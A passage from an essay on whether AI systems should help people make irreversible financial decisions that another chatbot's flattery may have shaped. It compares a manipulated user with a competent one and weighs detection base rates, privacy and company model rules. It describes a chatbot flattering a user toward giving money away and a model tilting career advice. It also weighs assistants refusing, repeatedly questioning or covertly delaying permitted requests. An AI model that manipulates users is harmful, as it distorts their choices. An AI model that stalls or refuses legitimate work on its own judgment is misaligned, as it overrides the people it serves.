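Lang's account of weakness also fits Tomas poorly. It mostly concerns people who abandon a demanding ideal because it requires too much sacrifice, and Tomas has adopted one. Lang treats a feeling of estrangement from one's old values as evidence that the change is real. Velleman would worry about the same feeling, since talk of "the old selfish Tomas" may be a way of suppressing a doubt. An assistant probably shouldn't give such remarks much weight in either direction.

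If the evidence doesn't settle what happened, Lang wants the adviser to leave its models unchanged and wait. Waiting does little harm when only the adviser's memory is at stake, but delaying a trust has consequences. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's approach, in which a rational choice gives some weight to the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. This at least takes into account what Tomas valued two months ago, without letting those values alone block his choice. But someone has to choose the weights, and nobody knows what Tomas will value in the future, partly because the assistant's own response will affect it.

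An AI isn't authorised to act on someone's values just because it models them accurately. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants seeking advice favoured an adviser that reasoned from their preferred values, even though its recommendation didn't follow those values. This preference weakened, and more participants opted out, when they considered the same advisers for tasks that gave the AI more autonomy.

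### When the assistant is the influence

Tomas might type his request into the same conversation that persuaded him. The chatbot would then have the full transcript, which is the best evidence available, but it would be a poor judge of it, because the training that led it to praise him might also lead it to rate the praise as harmless.

An AI can also tilt a choice without anyone intending it. *Model vs. User* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user asks Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, whether to leave a stable job for something more independent and less secure. While the user presents the two options evenly, the model leans towards independence. It leans less when the user returns to the subject of money. This is only one conversation, but it gives some reason to doubt an assistant that certifies its own neutrality.

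Lang calls a related difficulty the Interference Problem. People tend to give machines too much authority, so an adviser that tells a user who they really are may cause the user to become what it describes. Lang expects the risk to be greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly, are easily impressed and have few people to talk to. Where the user has no strong preference, Lang would have the adviser use only plain text and factual claims, worded to bias the user as little as possible.

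That helps, but the assistant's questions about Tomas's decision also influence it. A sensible rule would be that an AI that helped form an irreversible decision shouldn't be the only judge of it. Dutch law keeps a patient's recent psychiatrist out of the independent role for much the same reason. A model from a different company could read the transcript, although models that learned from similar text and raters may share faults. A person Tomas chooses would be better, if he has someone to ask.

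### The price in privacy

To check several of the seven signs, an AI would need to know the person's history. Lang mentions questionnaires, interviews, social media, search records, purchases and data from wearable devices as ways to learn someone's values. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues expect people to consult assistants even about their life goals, and list privacy and the moral limits of personalisation among the questions this raises.

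An assistant with twenty years of Tomas's messages would have good evidence about whether he had long felt guilty about money. But it would also hold the information a manipulator would want about him, and what his daughter once told him about her debts, which she never agreed to share with an AI. Keeping such records on everyone in case they make a surprising decision would be an odd way to protect their independence.

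The assistant could let the person bring evidence for one decision and then delete it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, has moved partly in this direction. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), under a new section, models should use context and memory proportionately and respect the user's privacy and control. When comparing job offers, for example, the model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, provided it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

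Tomas may refuse to share anything, and an assistant shouldn't treat that as a sign of manipulation. But it will then know less, so it may offer less help with an irreversible step. This puts private people at a disadvantage that seems impossible to remove entirely.

### How many flagged people were manipulated?

Suppose an assistant combined these signs into a single check that flags 90 per cent of manipulated people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. These figures are generous, given how poorly software has done at reading transcripts.

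The table compares two rates of manipulation, each for 1.3 million requests. The first, 1 in 1,300, is the rate at which Sharma and colleagues saw severe potential for distorted beliefs in Claude conversations. It gives some idea of what "rare" might mean, though it doesn't measure manipulated closure. The second rate, 20 per cent, is an assumption.

| | 1 in 1,300 manipulated | 20% manipulated |
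|---|---|---|
| Manipulated people | 1,000 | 260,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 234,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 64,950 | 52,000 |
| Share of flagged people who were manipulated | 1.4% | 81.8% |

The check is equally accurate in both columns. At the lower rate, about 72 people get a false alarm for every manipulated person it finds. At the higher rate, more than four out of five flags are correct.

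If a second check with the same accuracy were completely independent of the first, and the assistant acted only when both raised a flag, the share at the lower rate would rise from 1.4 to about 20 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if the second check also relied on Tomas's own account, because the two checks would then be far from independent.

The right rate for requests like Tomas's is unknown. People who ask an AI to put their savings where they can't get them back, after weeks of talking to one chatbot, are not typical users, and 20 per cent may be closer to the right rate for them than 1 in 1,300. Even 1 in 1,300 may be too high for people who just want an assistant to stop mentioning vegetarianism. An assistant would therefore do better to run such a check only when a request has high stakes and there is some specific reason for doubt, an approach that Quante's presumption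 of autonomy also supports.

The rate also limits how the assistant should respond to a flag. At the lower rate, a response does more good than harm only if it helps each manipulated person over 72 times as much as it hurts each person who wasn't manipulated. A polite question may meet that standard, but a refusal almost certainly won't. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, similarly asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to look for the best response to all of them, because Claude's responses work more like policies than individual choices.

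### Five responses and the charge of paternalism

An assistant has more options than obeying or refusing.

| Response | What it costs someone like Mara | What it does for someone like Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Nothing | May make the manipulation permanent |
| Ask how the decision came about | A few minutes and some irritation | May show him that he heard only one side |
| Delay | Weeks, and whatever the money would have done in them | Gives him time away from the chatbot |
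| Comply reversibly | Protection against weakening later | Strangers get help, and he can still change his mind |
| Decline to help make it irrevocable | A trip to a solicitor | Leaves the last step to someone who may look more closely |

Mara could call everything after the first row paternalistic, since she is competent and the money is hers. The usual reply is that the harder a decision is to undo, the stronger the evidence should be that it is the person's own. Mara would lose a month if the assistant wrongly delayed her, while Tomas would permanently lose his savings if it wrongly helped him.

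This reply has the advantage of not depending on what the person has decided. The assistant can check itself by imagining different beneficiaries. If it would set up an irrevocable trust for Tomas's children without asking any questions, but would hesitate if the money were going to strangers, it is judging the content of his decision.

But if the main point of Mara's plan is to protect her resolution, a revocable trust won't do that. Delay can have irreversible effects too. She might die before acting and leave everything to her children under an old will, and medicine next spring could come too late for someone who needs it this winter. People also make irreversible choices, such as having a child, without having to prove that the wish is their own.

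These objections seem to justify shorter delays and fewer refusals. They are much weaker against asking questions, which is a small burden on Mara even if the assistant asks everyone who wants something irrevocable. They also imply that good answers should settle the matter. An assistant that asks Mara the same questions every week until she gives up is no longer checking whether the decision is hers.

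Declining to help Mara is also different from preventing her from acting, because she can still go to a solicitor. That difference will shrink if AI systems come to handle most of this work. If every assistant declined, the effect would be close to the limits on binding commitments that Christiano leaned towards, but no legislature would have voted for them.

The least defensible response, which is not in the table, is to accept Mara's instruction and then delay carrying it out, hoping she will reconsider. An assistant that does this deceives her as well as overruling her.

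### The companies' rules

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* dates from January 2026. The version in force in late November 2026 allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition resembles Mele's idea of bypassing and, like it, makes praise mixed with argument hard to classify. Under the constitution, Claude should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people at once.

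These honesty rules cover only what Claude asserts. They forbid it to treat Tomas as his chatbot did, but they don't settle what it should do when another chatbot has already treated someone that way. The relevant passages are those on autonomy and harm. Claude should respect people's right to make choices within their own purview, even risky ones, and may voice concern. It should weigh how reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the person may be. It should never regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and it should say so when it declines part of a task. The constitution leaves Claude to judge how to weigh these considerations.

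One passage treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Tomas would warmly endorse his reliance on the chatbot, so this standard needs something like Christman's requirement that nothing has distorted the reflection.

OpenAI's Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026, now has five core values, including human agency. According to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, though OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully live up to the document. Infobae reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. A chatbot that followed this rule would have been much better for Tomas in the fourth week, even though he would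 have had much less use for it.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with its predecessor and found the "red line" principles unchanged. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these included a commitment not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, so that commitment presumably still stands. Two of the details thezvi describes bear on closure. When the model expects that someone might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with them, which amounts to the second response in the table. And controlling side effects, formerly a rule that nobody could override, is now a default that users can explicitly set aside. This respects Mara, but Tomas can set it aside just as easily. (By thezvi's account, the change may make little practical difference, given what users could already do.)

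### The same message from Mara and Tomas

Each of them has made two requests, and the assistant should treat them separately. It can agree at once not to raise the moral question again, because either of them can easily reverse this by bringing the subject up. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction from a user replaced an earlier one that it contradicted, and the same rule makes sense here. The assistant should add that it will still tell them if, say, the trust's managers turn out to be stealing.

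With the trust, however, the assistant should ask Mara and Tomas the same few questions before helping, since it can't tell them apart. How did you come to this decision? Who disagreed with you, and what did they say? What would happen if you changed your mind? Why does it need to be irrevocable?

Mara can answer in five minutes. She names two friends who think she is wrong and explains why one of them nearly persuaded her. She wants the trust to be irrevocable because she knows what she is like when her son is in trouble. The assistant should then help her, including with making the trust irrevocable, and might suggest that a lawyer review the terms. If she refuses to answer because she is sick of the subject, it can offer a revocable trust and tell her plainly that a lawyer can set up an irrevocable one. That would be slightly unjust to her, but probably tolerable.

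Tomas answers honestly that he talked it over with a chatbot, that nobody disagreed, and that the chatbot suggested making the trust irrevocable so that he couldn't lose his nerve. This moves him out of the group where flags are nearly always wrong, though it doesn't prove manipulation. The assistant could offer to set up monthly payments to the same charity straight away, and suggest that he spend a month without the chatbot and talk to someone he trusts. It should tell him that it won't help with the irrevocable step yet, and what would change that.

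Suppose he comes back after the month. He has had a bad-tempered lunch with his daughter, read two philosophers who think he is wrong, and looked at how the chatbot responds to people who put their children first. He still wants the trust. The assistant should now help him, even if it suspects that he would never have started thinking this way without the praise. He has had a fair chance to reject the view. If the assistant kept waiting until he gave a different answer, it would be testing what he decided rather than whether the decision was his own.

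He could also come back the next morning and claim to have done all this, and the assistant usually can't check. Askell and Carlsmith observe that someone who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for what follows. That seems fair if Tomas invented the story himself, but less fair if the chatbot told him what to say.
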